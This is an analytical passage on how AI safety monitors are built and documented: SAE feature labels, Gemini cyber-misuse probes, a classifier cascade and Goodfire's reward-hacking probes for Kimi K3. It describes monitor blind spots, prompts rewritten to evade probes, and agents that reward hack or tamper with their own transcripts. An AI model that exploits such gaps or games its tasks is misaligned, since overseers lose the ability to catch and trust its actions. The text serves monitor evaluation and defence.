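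A low score is also ambiguous, because the latent may have no clear meaning or the label may describe it badly. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that tests that rely on a written label make these two explanations hard to separate. A high score shows that the label predicts the latent's activity on the sampled texts, but no label score measures recall.

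### What the top examples leave out

People tend to judge a latent by its strongest examples, which the page shows first. Before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that this practice could be misleading for neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron's top examples in one dataset could suggest a single simple concept, while its top examples in another dataset suggested a different one.

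When EleutherAI gave the labelling model only the strongest examples, the labels were also worse: they were too narrow and predicted weaker activations poorly. Labels from examples drawn evenly across the whole activation range did better. Some sites already show part of that range. A page in Stanford NLP Group's *Concept* series, for a feature labelled "HTML comment tags", shows the top activations first and then texts from lower intervals. Even the top texts include many Python comments, which begin with a hash sign and are not HTML.

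Examples from the whole range still have one thing in common: the latent is active on all of them. A reader cannot see the texts that should have activated it and did not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a way to look for those. Their main test used an SAE with about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the same layer as latent 11320, and proceeded as follows:

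1. They searched 2 million tokens of the Pile for passages that activate a latent and kept 15, of which ten were the strongest.
2. They clipped each passage to the activating token and ten tokens on either side.
3. They gave the clipped passages to a language model, without any label, and had it write ten new texts of the same kind.
4. They ran the new texts through Gemma and counted how many activated the latent. That share is the latent's sensitivity.

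Tian and colleagues left out the label because, in early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. They attribute this to labels sometimes being too general and imprecise.

Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues describe this as many interpretable features with poor sensitivity. The 82 are 6% of the group, which is a small share for a research collection but a considerable risk for a developer who picks one latent by its page. Interpretability predicted sensitivity only weakly (correlation 0.24), and density hardly predicted it.

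To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. Three of the eight clear latents with a sensitivity of zero may have failed because of a flaw in the test, since their new texts began with the relevant words and had no context before them.

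The selection of latents limits the results more. Tian and colleagues dropped any latent with fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens. Latent 11320, with a density of 0.308%, would easily pass, but a latent with a density below 0.0005% would be active on fewer than ten of those tokens. Latents for rare misuse could easily have densities that low. They also dropped latents that often failed to activate on their own clipped examples, which removed 79% of the remaining latents in the widest SAEs. The sensitivity figures therefore describe fairly common latents that need little context.

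Judging by the second filter, many latents depend on words more than ten tokens away, so a short snippet like those on feature pages may not reproduce the activation. A record should therefore store the whole passage up to the activating token.

Ten texts per latent are enough to compare SAEs but too few to approve a monitor. If a latent is active on all ten, a developer can be 95% confident only that its true sensitivity is above 74%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Showing a sensitivity above 95% with the same confidence takes at least 59 texts without a miss, the same minimum as for Gao's 5% limit on false alarms. Even that result would not establish the monitor's recall, because sensitivity covers only texts that resemble the latent's known examples, and a person trying to evade the monitor will write texts that don't.

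### Absorbed and dense latents

One cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption, which results from how SAEs learn. A general latent is inactive on some of the cases its label covers because a more specific latent is active instead. Tian and colleagues give the example of a latent for mathematics that is inactive on algebra.

This happens because the training loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent. Suppose the model represents an algebra problem as m + a, where m is a direction for mathematics and a is a direction for algebra. The SAE could use one latent for m and another for a, for a total penalty of 2λ. Alternatively, the algebra latent's direction could be m + a, which reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of λ. The second solution has a lower loss, but it works only if the mathematics latent is inactive on algebra problems, because otherwise the SAE would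 add m twice.

A latent for hacking could be inactive on SQL injection, a common attack on databases, if the SAE has a separate latent for it. The hacking latent's top examples would all still be about hacking, so a reader couldn't see the gap from its page. A developer can look for such gaps by testing each subtype of misuse separately. Neuronpedia's pages also list the latents most similar to the one displayed, which could help the developer find the specific latents that activate instead. The developer may then need to monitor several latents together.

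A wider SAE has more room for specific latents, so absorption could become more common as width grows. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 65,000 to between 0.85 and 0.87 at a million, though they did not test whether absorption was the reason. A narrower SAE may therefore be better for a monitor, even if a wider one reconstructs activations more accurately.

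Some latents have the opposite problem and are active almost everywhere. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) uses Neuronpedia's densities for Gemma Scope and calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. A monitor that flagged any activity in a dense latent would flag practically every message. Latent 11320 is active on far fewer than 10% of tokens, and the latent with the label about deception and manipulation is active on 2%.

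Dense latents are not simply training errors. When Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' directions from a layer's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Some dense latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that begin with a certain letter.

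The most misleading features for a monitor seem to be those whose topic changes with the text. For example, latents 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B point in nearly opposite directions. In one text, they distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. A person who saw several examples from the first text could reasonably label one of the latents "casinos". Examples therefore have to come from many separate documents, and a record should state how many.

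### What an example set should hold

The examples in a record help readers understand the latent and let others estimate how often the monitor is right. Top-activating examples help somewhat with understanding but hardly at all with the estimate. A random sample can help with both, provided that the record gives the size of the group from which each part of the sample was drawn.

Suppose a monitor on one latent processes a million requests (again with invented numbers), and reviewers check 200 at random from each of three groups:

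| Group | Requests | Checked | Harmful among those checked | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 200 | 120 | 3,000 |
| Active, below the threshold | 35,000 | 200 | 2 | 350 |
| Inactive | 960,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who had only the 600 texts would count 122 harmful ones, of which the monitor flagged 120, and conclude that its recall was 98%. Weighting the groups by size gives an estimate of 3,000 of 3,350, or 90%. That estimate is still uncertain, because finding no harmful requests among 200 inactive ones is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the inactive group would contain about 14,300 missed requests, and recall would be 17%. Reviewers would have to check about 8,200 inactive requests and find none harmful to lower that upper limit to 350 missed requests.

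Because so much checking takes a lot of work, the example set should also include harmful cases that the developer collected without looking at the latent's scores. The share of these cases that the monitor flags directly estimates recall, at least for misuse of the same kinds. The cases should cover each subtype separately because of absorption, and their wording should vary because a latent may respond only to one word.

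Near misses are harmless texts that resemble the target. For latent 11320, they would include bug reports, security lectures and requests to patch a vulnerability. They show whether the monitor can distinguish misuse from harmless text on the same topic, which random harmless samples rarely reveal. EleutherAI's method of taking texts from similar latents can supply more near misses, including some the developer would not have thought of.

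A developer should also keep every confirmed miss and false alarm, so that anyone revalidating the monitor can test whether a change has fixed them. These known failures should go in a separate file, because adding them to the random sample would make the monitor look worse than it is. Any that were already in the random sample should also stay there, since removing them would make the monitor look better than it is.

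The record also needs the rule that produced each sample: the dataset and its revision, the number of tokens searched, the passage length, the random seed, how duplicates were treated and how the activation range was divided. The method of division can change the sample considerably. Suppose activations range from 0 to 100, 90% of active tokens score below 10, and a monitor's threshold is 10. Dividing the tokens into ten groups of equal size would put only one group above the threshold, while dividing the range into ten intervals of equal width would put nine above it. If the examples are users' conversations, the developer may have to keep the texts private, but can still publish the rule and the counts.

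## Gemini's cyber-misuse probes: training data, thresholds and test scores

The developers of a probe decide in advance what it should detect, so the training examples, threshold and tests matter more in its record than a label does. Kramár and colleagues published the fullest public account of these choices in January 2026. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the misuse probes in Google's user-facing versions of Gemini, but the researchers do not identify any probe they tested as the one in production.

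Cyber misuse is a hard case for a monitor, because attacks resemble ordinary programming as well as defensive work.

### Three ways to combine the tokens

The mean linear probe, described earlier, gives every token equal weight, so it misses a harmful request that is a small part of a long prompt. The long prompts in the Gemini tests average more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them code, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. In an invented example where each token of the request scores 5 and every other token scores −1, the request would have to fill more than a sixth of a 900,000-token prompt, or 150,000 tokens, for the mean to rise above 0. But the short attacks in the study are all under 10,000 tokens.

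An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. A small network first turns each activation into a shorter list of numbers, y. The probe then has two lists of weights, q and v, and computes

score = Σ exp(q·y)(v·y) / Σ exp(q·y),

where both sums run over all the tokens. The product v·y is a token's score, and exp(q·y) determines how much it counts. A pair of q and v is called a head, and a probe with several heads adds up their scores.

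This works well on short prompts. Suppose a request has 100 tokens with v·y = 5 and q·y = 5, and the other tokens have v·y = −1 and q·y = 0. Each token of the request then counts about 148 times as much as any other token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the score is about 4.7. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, there are enough other tokens to outweigh the request, and the score is −0.9. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the plain attention probe flagged none of the ordinary long prompts and missed most of the long attacks, which contradicts their statement in one place that attention probes flag too much on long inputs.

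The probe selected for further experiments has ten heads and limits each average to a window of ten consecutive tokens. It computes the attention-weighted average in every window and takes the highest. In the example, a window inside the request has an average of 5 no matter how much code surrounds it.

When a probe takes the maximum score across windows, every extra window adds a chance of a false alarm, as each extra check did in Gao's example. If each window had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, independently of the others, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows would have a 59% chance of being flagged. The tests also included MultiMax, a more extreme design that takes the highest single-token value for each head. One version with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts.

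Another linear design shows how much the combining rule matters. Its developers train a mean linear probe, but in operation they replace the average with the highest value of a running average that favours recent tokens. This reduces the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%, but raises the share of ordinary long prompts flagged from 0.5% to 13.55%. Each version has its own threshold, which may account for part of the difference. A record has to state separately the combining rules used in training and in operation. For an attention probe, it also has to include the small network, since q and v can't be used without it.

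Training a probe on long prompts is an alternative to changing its design. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.34% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

### The examples behind the probe

Kramár and colleagues split their data into three parts, with no prompt in more than one. They fitted the probes on the training data, chose seeds and thresholds on the validation data, and measured errors on the test data. The first four columns below come from the paper, and the last gives the test-set size that best fits the published error rates.

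| Set | In training | In validation | Test size listed | Test size that fits the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | 33,132 | Too large to tell |
| Ordinary requests with long code | No | No | 812 | 812 |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Not listed | 149 |
| Harmless security conversations | Yes | No | Not listed | 61 |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | 918 | 431 |
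| Long attacks | No | No | 1,718 | 231 |
| Attack conversations | Yes | No | 320 | 259 |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | 17,108 | Too large to tell |
| Adaptive red-teaming prompts | No | No | 431 | 431 |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. The adaptive red-teaming prompts are attacks that a language model rewrote to get past the monitor.

A reader can work out the last column from the error rates, since each rate must be a whole number of prompts divided by the size of the set. The miss rates on long attacks include 3.03%, 4.76%, 87.88% and 99.13%, which are 7, 11, 203 and 229 out of 231. A set of 1,718 prompts could not produce 4.76% or 87.88%. The only long-attack rate that does not fit 231 is for the probe trained on long prompts, and the author who ran the other final probe evaluations did not test that probe.

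Part of the gap may come from a check for leakage. The team removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks from the evaluation because they contained the same underlying requests as the short training data. That leaves 436, which is still more than 231. A smaller test set makes the measured miss rate less precise. Seven misses in 231 prompts are compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 1.5% to 6%, and that range would be much narrower with 1,718 prompts.

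The appendix also lists validation prompts, including 429 long attacks, for five sets that the main text excludes from validation. If the team used these prompts to choose the threshold, the long-input results are less independent than the main text suggests.

The training set is small, with 3,175 examples listed in the appendix: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attack conversations. According to the main text, training also included harmless security questions, but the appendix does not list how many. The selected probe missed a quarter of the attack conversations in the test, possibly in part because it was trained on so few.

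The team made the test harder by changing the source of the ordinary prompts. The training traffic came from one Google product, and the validation and test traffic came from another. Validation used only prompts unrelated to coding, and the test used only coding prompts. This checks for distribution shift better than a random split, in which the test prompts would resemble the training prompts. The rate for ordinary short prompts therefore applies to coding requests, and the record of a monitor for general chat would need a separate rate.

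Real users wrote some of these prompts. According to the paper, Google removed personally identifiable information from the coding and chat traffic. The paper does not describe how this was done, how often it failed, or who could read the prompts. These details matter for privacy, and the removal method can also affect the probe's accuracy. For example, if the software replaced each name with a placeholder, live traffic would contain names that were absent from the probe's training data.

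A record can include the product, the dates, the scrubbing method and the number of prompts without reproducing anyone's text. A hash of each data file would let an internal auditor confirm which data the team used. Any deletion rule should also cover stored activations, since Duan's probes could detect personal information from activations alone.

### A hundred seeds for each design

Retraining a probe with a new seed can make it better or worse at detecting its target, but the target stays the same because the labels do. An SAE can lose a latent altogether when it is retrained with a new seed.

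Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. They compared it with the median seed, the one in the middle of the ranking, and with the seed that turned out best on the test data. Their weighted errors on the test data were:

| Design | Median seed | Chosen seed | Best seed on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
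| Plain attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Mean linear | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear with running average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

Choosing seeds by validation error helped only a little, and for the last design it chose a seed slightly worse than the median. It often missed better seeds, probably because the validation data contained no long prompts, conversations or jailbreaks. The best plain attention seed had a lower test error than any seed of the selected design, so a validation set closer to the test set might have led to a different design.

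The record should give the number of seeds tried, the selection rule and the spread of results, as well as the selected seed. Without the spread, someone who retrains the probe once and gets a higher error can't tell whether they made a mistake or the difference is normal variation between seeds.

The team also used AlphaEvolve to generate and test about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The resulting design had a weighted error of 2.53%, about the same as the selected probe's. The search used some long prompts to score the candidates, although the probes did not train on them. Records of such searches need to include these prompts too, because they influenced the design but would not appear in a list of training data.

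Kramár and colleagues selected this probe because it beat the older designs on the test data and its results varied less than those of a close rival. Because the test data influenced the selection, the probe's test error slightly understates its true error, and a record for deployment would need results from a fresh test set.

### How the threshold rule weighs mistakes

To set each threshold, the team tried different values and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. The weights are 50 for ordinary traffic flagged, 5 for attacks missed and 2 for harmless security questions flagged. Suppose three thresholds give these (invented) rates:

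| Threshold | Ordinary prompts flagged | Attacks missed | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 3% | 50 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 115 |
| Middle | 0.7% | 8% | 50 × 0.7 + 5 × 8 = 75 |
| High | 0.2% | 15% | 50 × 0.2 + 5 × 15 = 85 |

The rule selects the middle one. Dividing each sum by the total weight would turn it into an average without changing the order.

If the main text describes the splits correctly, the validation data contained no harmless security questions, so the weight of 2 affected only the test score and not any threshold. A security professional who saw that weight in a record could wrongly conclude that the developers had adjusted the threshold to protect requests like theirs.

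The weights apply to error rates, not to individual mistakes. The appendix lists 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 short attacks for validation. One flagged ordinary prompt therefore adds 50/8,283, or 0.0060, to the sum, and one missed attack adds 5/483, or 0.0104, which is 1.7 times as much despite the smaller weight. If one live prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the same weights would make a missed attack count about 1,000 times as much as a false flag. A record should state how many false flags are meant to equal one missed attack, because the ratio implied by the weights changes with the mix of traffic.

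Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it once because the thresholds let too many attacks through. For the selected design, the change increased the share of ordinary short prompts flagged from 0.21% to 0.7% and reduced the share of short attacks missed from 16.71% to 8.58%. The earlier weight and the reason for dropping it belong in the record, since a future developer may otherwise try the same weight again.

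### Error rates on the nine test sets

The table shows the main results for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the prompts after reading written instructions.

| Test set | Mean linear | Plain attention | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests with long code | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
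| Short harmless security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attack conversations | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Adaptive red-teaming prompts | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
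| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The rolling window reduces missed long attacks from 87.88% to 3.03%, but raises the share of ordinary long prompts flagged from zero to 1.23%. It does almost nothing for adaptive red-teaming prompts, of which the selected probe misses 42.46%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. An operator could not detect this weakness from the selected probe's weighted error of 2.64%, or tell from the mean linear probe's weighted error of 6.18% that it misses nearly every long attack.

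The selected probe wrongly flags harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary short prompts, so a company whose staff defend computer networks should expect far more interruptions than the 0.7% rate implies. The 11.48% rate for security conversations is a rough estimate. It comes from seven flags in 61 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

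Whether a probe outperforms a language model depends on the weight given to each type of error. According to a caption in the paper, the probes perform better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but elsewhere the paper describes their performance as comparable. In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a lower weighted error than every probe. With the earlier weight of 1 for missed attacks, two rolling-window probes rank first. Any comparison in a record should therefore include the separate error rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

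The comparison with linear probes may also be somewhat unfair. When the team repeated the work on an open model, Gemma 2 9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81 on public datasets. Earlier researchers had reached about 0.95 with logistic regression, which is also linear. The team attributes the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Poor settings could have raised the linear probe's errors on Gemini too, although dilution is enough to explain its failure on long prompts.

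### Recomputing the weighted error

The printed formula is a weighted average of the error rates on the test sets. For the selected probe, the two sets of ordinary prompts contribute 50 × (0.7 + 1.23) = 96.5, the two sets of security questions contribute 2 × (6.71 + 11.48) = 36.4, and the five sets of attacks contribute 5 × 82.73 = 413.7. Dividing the total of 546.5 by the sum of the weights, 129, gives an error of 4.2%, but the paper reports 2.64%.

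Neither the appendix on data nor the one on weights explains the difference, but the other results do. The reported figure appears if one first averages the sets of each kind and then applies each weight once:

| Kind of error | Average rate | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic flagged | 0.965% | 50 | 48.3 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 9.095% | 2 | 18.2 |
| Attacks missed | 16.546% | 5 | 82.7 |
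| **Total** | | 57 | 149.2 |

Dividing 149.2 by 57 gives 2.62%, and rounding in the published 0.7% can account for the remaining difference of 0.02 percentage points. Within rounding, the same calculation reproduces the weighted errors of all 16 classifiers in the main results and all 15 in the appendix that gives missed attacks a weight of 1. The team evidently averaged by kind, but the printed formula omits that step.

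The omission can change which probe looks better. The mean linear probe has the better reported score, 6.18% against 8.63% for the linear probe with a running average, but under the printed formula it has the worse one, 12.3% against 8.5%. Adding a sixth set of attacks would also increase the total weight on attacks under the printed formula, but not under averaging by kind.

The thresholds are probably unaffected, because the validation data apparently had only one set of ordinary prompts and one of attacks, and the two methods agree in that case. A record could prevent this kind of confusion by including the scoring code and the raw counts for every set, such as "7 of 231 missed". A reader could then have found the step in minutes, without having to infer the size of the test sets.

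### A language model for the uncertain cases

A monitor can avoid most of the computation of running a language model by using it only when the probe's score is inconclusive. This arrangement, called a cascade, needs two thresholds. The monitor passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. The language model classifies the prompts that score in between.

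Kramár and colleagues combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The combination works because the two make different mistakes. The selected probe misses fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks, while Flash is better on adaptive red-teaming prompts and conversations. The advantage is uncertain because most of the error ranges overlap. The team drew the cost and error curves by trying many thresholds and plotting the test results. They do not consider this a problem, since they varied only one quantity, but it could make the best point look slightly better than it would on new data.

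The paper gives two figures for the share of prompts sent to Flash at the cascade's best setting. A graph label gives 8%, and an appendix gives about 3%. At a million prompts a day, that would mean either 80,000 calls or about 30,000. Even the correct percentage would not determine the cost, because a 900,000-token prompt costs far more to process than a short question. A record should give both the number of prompts and the number of tokens that reach the language model.

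The lowest-error cascade uses a single fixed pair of thresholds. An operator with a fixed budget could use one pair for some prompts and another for the rest, but the error of that mixture is an average of the two pairs' errors, so it is never below the better one. A single fixed pair is also easy to write down and easier to debug. It is more secure too, because an attacker facing randomly chosen pairs could resend a prompt until it was checked against the more lenient one.

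Besides covering the probe, a cascade's record has to name the version of the language model and include its instructions, because changing either can alter the error rate even if the probe stays the same. The team used instructions from colleagues and found no significant improvement from eight alternatives, but did not publish the original instructions. The record should also give the share of known attacks that score below the lower threshold. Those attacks never reach the language model, so improving it would not catch them.

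### What Google withheld

Running or auditing the probe would require several details missing from the paper. The paper describes the hook point as the layer "halfway through the model" but gives neither the layer number nor the total number of layers. It names Gemini 2.5 Flash but not the exact version. It also omits the thresholds, the winning seeds, the trained weights and the prompts. For the production system, it omits the design in use, the threshold, the share of live prompts flagged and what happens after a flag.

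There are good reasons to keep some of these details private. A threshold could help an attacker judge how far a prompt has to change to avoid being flagged, and users' prompts are confidential. A layer number seems less sensitive, since outsiders cannot read Gemini's activations. All of these details could still go in an internal record that an auditor can inspect. Outsiders can repeat the work on Gemma 2 9B, which used an open model and public data, but it tested for topics such as news and ethics, not cyber misuse.

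Anthropic has published a flag rate from live traffic, which Google left out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the cascade ran on production traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring real exchanges without blocking them. A linear probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the final score for those exchanges was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one for every 110 that the probe escalated. The paper compares this with 0.38% for an older system, a figure that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports as the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations. A table in the 2026 paper gives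 0.073% for the previous generation, so much of the apparent improvement may come from differences in measurement. A live flag rate helps estimate the burden on users and reviewers, but measuring how many attacks the system misses still requires tests on labelled attacks, like Google's.

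## Goodfire's monitors for Kimi K3: a feature made by one company for another's model

Several companies each hold part of the information needed for a record of the Kimi K3 monitors. Google could write the whole record for its Gemini probes alone, because it made the models, the probes and the software that runs them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made Kimi K3 and released its weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the monitors, which have been available since October 2026 through Baseten, a host that runs open models for paying customers. The evidence that the monitors work comes from Goodfire, which sells them.

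### Finding a direction for cheating

An AI agent is reward hacking when it gets a high score on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted, for example by stealing the answer key or manipulating the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour in open models. The tests covered Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

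The signal is a difference-in-means direction. To find one, a developer runs the model on examples of hacking and on clean examples, stores the activations from one hook point, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on hacking examples) − (mean activation on clean examples).

A new activation x has the score v·x. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per token. Two hacking examples have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), so their mean is (5, 2). Two clean examples have activations (1, 2) and (3, 0), so their mean is (2, 1). The direction v is (3, 1). The hacking examples score 13 and 21, and the clean ones score 5 and 9. The midpoint of the two means scores 12, which is a natural threshold. This gives a linear probe with w = (3, 1) and b = −12.

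Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* introduces probes with a simpler method, without the subtraction. A researcher averages a model's activations on texts about cats, gets something like (0.8, 0, 0.35), and takes the direction from zero to that point. That direction also contains whatever all texts have in common. Subtracting the mean for a second set of texts removes what the two sets share and leaves what differs between them on average.

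Some of those differences may be unrelated to cheating. Suppose the first number in the toy model tracks cheating and the second tracks mentions of test files. If only the hacking examples mention test files, the means might be (5, 6) and (2, 1), which gives v = (3, 5) and a threshold of 28. An honest agent repairing a test file, with an activation of (2, 6), would score 36 and trigger a false alarm. If the clean examples also mention test files, their mean becomes (2, 6), v becomes (3, 0) and the threshold becomes 10.5. The honest agent then scores 6, which is below the threshold. The feature depends on the clean examples as much as on the hacking ones, so an outsider needs both sets to check it.

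Checking v is easier than checking an SAE if both sets of examples are available, because averaging has no random starting point. Anyone with the same examples, model and hook point should get almost exactly the same v, provided they also know which tokens the developer averaged over and whether the developer rescaled v. For example, shrinking (3, 1) to a length of 1 lowers the threshold from 12 to about 3.8.

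Goodfire built its direction from simple synthetic code examples, which are very different from an agent's long session of commands, files and error messages. It reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. To judge how far, a customer needs separate error rates for each kind of session, including harmless discussion of cheating. Goodfire supports its interpretation of the direction with the web texts that activate it most. One describes computers designed to do well in speed tests, and another describes an image system that hid information it would need later. Because these texts are descriptions of cheating rather than records of an agent doing it, a user who asks Kimi K3 for an essay on gamed benchmarks might also trigger the monitor.

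### What counts as a hack

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) across the three models and three common benchmarks for agents. It defines reward hacking broadly. The definition includes copying a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem, but also recognising that a task is an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, although a conscientious programmer might reason about hidden tests too.

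A single recall figure can hide large differences between such cases. Suppose a test set has 80 rollouts in which the agent only reasons about hidden tests and 20 in which it steals the answers. A monitor that catches 79 of the first kind and 14 of the second has a recall of 93%, but it misses 30% of the thefts. A customer worried about theft would need separate counts for each kind.

The error rates also depend on what the labellers could see. Suppose they read only the agent's written reasoning and mark 900 sessions as clean, although 40 of these contain a hack that the agent never mentioned. The probe flags 36 of the 40, along with 14 of the sessions without a hack. Its measured false positive rate is 50 in 900, or 5.6%, but its true rate is 14 in 860, or 1.6%. Labellers who also had the agent's commands, its file accesses and the published solutions could find more of the unmentioned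 hacks. Wrongly marking sessions as hacks, for example because the agent showed ordinary caution about hidden tests, could make the probe look better than it is.

This matters especially for Goodfire's comparison of its probes with chain-of-thought monitors, in which a second language model reads the reasoning an agent writes as it works. Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks these monitors miss. It argues that written reasoning is becoming less dependable, noting that agents in the July attack on Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts. It also cites a counterpoint by Von Arx and Deng (2025), published by the evaluation organisation METR, that written reasoning can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful.

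Catching hacks that another monitor misses is different from catching more of them. In an invented test with 100 hacks, the results might be:

| | Reasoning monitor flags | Reasoning monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Probe misses | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The probe catches ten hacks that the reasoning monitor misses, but its recall is lower. Running both would catch 90 hacks, which could justify adding the probe, but would also produce the false alarms of both. A useful comparison therefore gives the number of hacks flagged by both monitors, by only the probe, by only the reasoning monitor, and by neither, with the same four counts for clean sessions. It also names the second language model and includes its instructions, because any probe would look good next to a weak monitor.

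Kimi K3's weights are public, so outsiders can in principle repeat the tests. The main obstacle is size, since the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and its weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. A university group might have to ask someone who already hosts the model to run the tests, and the group would still need Goodfire's examples and labels.

### Two pairs of error rates

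Press reports on the Baseten product give two different pairs of figures for Kimi K3. In one, the monitor catches 94% of harmful sessions and flags 8.7% of safe ones; in the other, the figures are 93% and 5.5%. Even these small differences change the amount of work the monitor creates. The table applies both pairs to a million sessions, with three assumptions about how many are harmful.

| Harmful sessions | True and false flags at 93% and 5.5% | Share of flags that are right | True and false flags at 94% and 8.7% | Share of flags that are right |
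|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 465,000 and 27,500 | 94% | 470,000 and 43,500 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 and 54,450 | 15% | 9,400 and 86,130 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 and about 55,000 | 0.17% | 94 and about 87,000 | 0.11% |

If one session in 10,000 is harmful, the first pair catches one more harmful session per million sessions but raises about 32,000 more false flags. If a share p of sessions is harmful, each extra catch comes with 3.2 × (1 − p)/p extra false flags. That is about three when half the sessions are harmful, which may be a good tradeoff.

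The rate in the top row is similar to the lowest rate of hacking that Goodfire found on its benchmarks, and the uses Goodfire proposes are mostly in training, where hacking is common. A developer could pause a run in which the model is cheating, or find and repair a broken task that encourages cheating. A false alarm during training wastes a little computing time. In a customer's live session, it could interrupt honest work, and harmful sessions may be much rarer. A record has to include the use the threshold was meant for, because error rates that are excellent for training can be unusable for live sessions.

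Neither pair would suit a monitor that sends every flag to a person. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, a reviewer using the tighter setting would read about 590 flagged sessions for each harmful one. The false positive rate would have to fall from 5.5% to about 0.009% for half the flags to be correct at the same recall. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 32,000 safe sessions with no false flags.

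Either pair could work for the first stage of a cascade, since Anthropic's linear probe escalated a similar share of traffic. The looser setting for Kimi K3 would escalate about 58% more safe sessions than the tighter one. A first stage can still produce many false flags. Goodfire gives the example of an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts, and a 5.5% false positive rate on that many safe transcripts would produce about 26 million flags.

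A record would show which version, threshold and test set each pair belongs to. Without one, a customer has at least three explanations to consider:

- **Two thresholds.** The pairs could be two settings of the same monitor. The customer could then choose between them.
- **Two versions.** Goodfire might have retrained the monitor or moved its hook point between the two measurements. The customer would then need to know which version Baseten runs.
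- **Two test sets.** The same monitor at the same threshold could produce both pairs if one set contained harder safe sessions. The customer would then want the set that more closely resembled its own traffic.

The raw counts matter here for the same reason as with the Gemini probes. If the 5.5% came from 3 flags in 55 sessions, the true rate could easily be 8.7%. If the test had only 100 bad sessions, the difference between 93% and 94% recall would be one session.

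The record should define "session" next to the counts. Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens, and one company may count a week of an agent's work as one session while another starts a new one for each task.

### Who holds which facts

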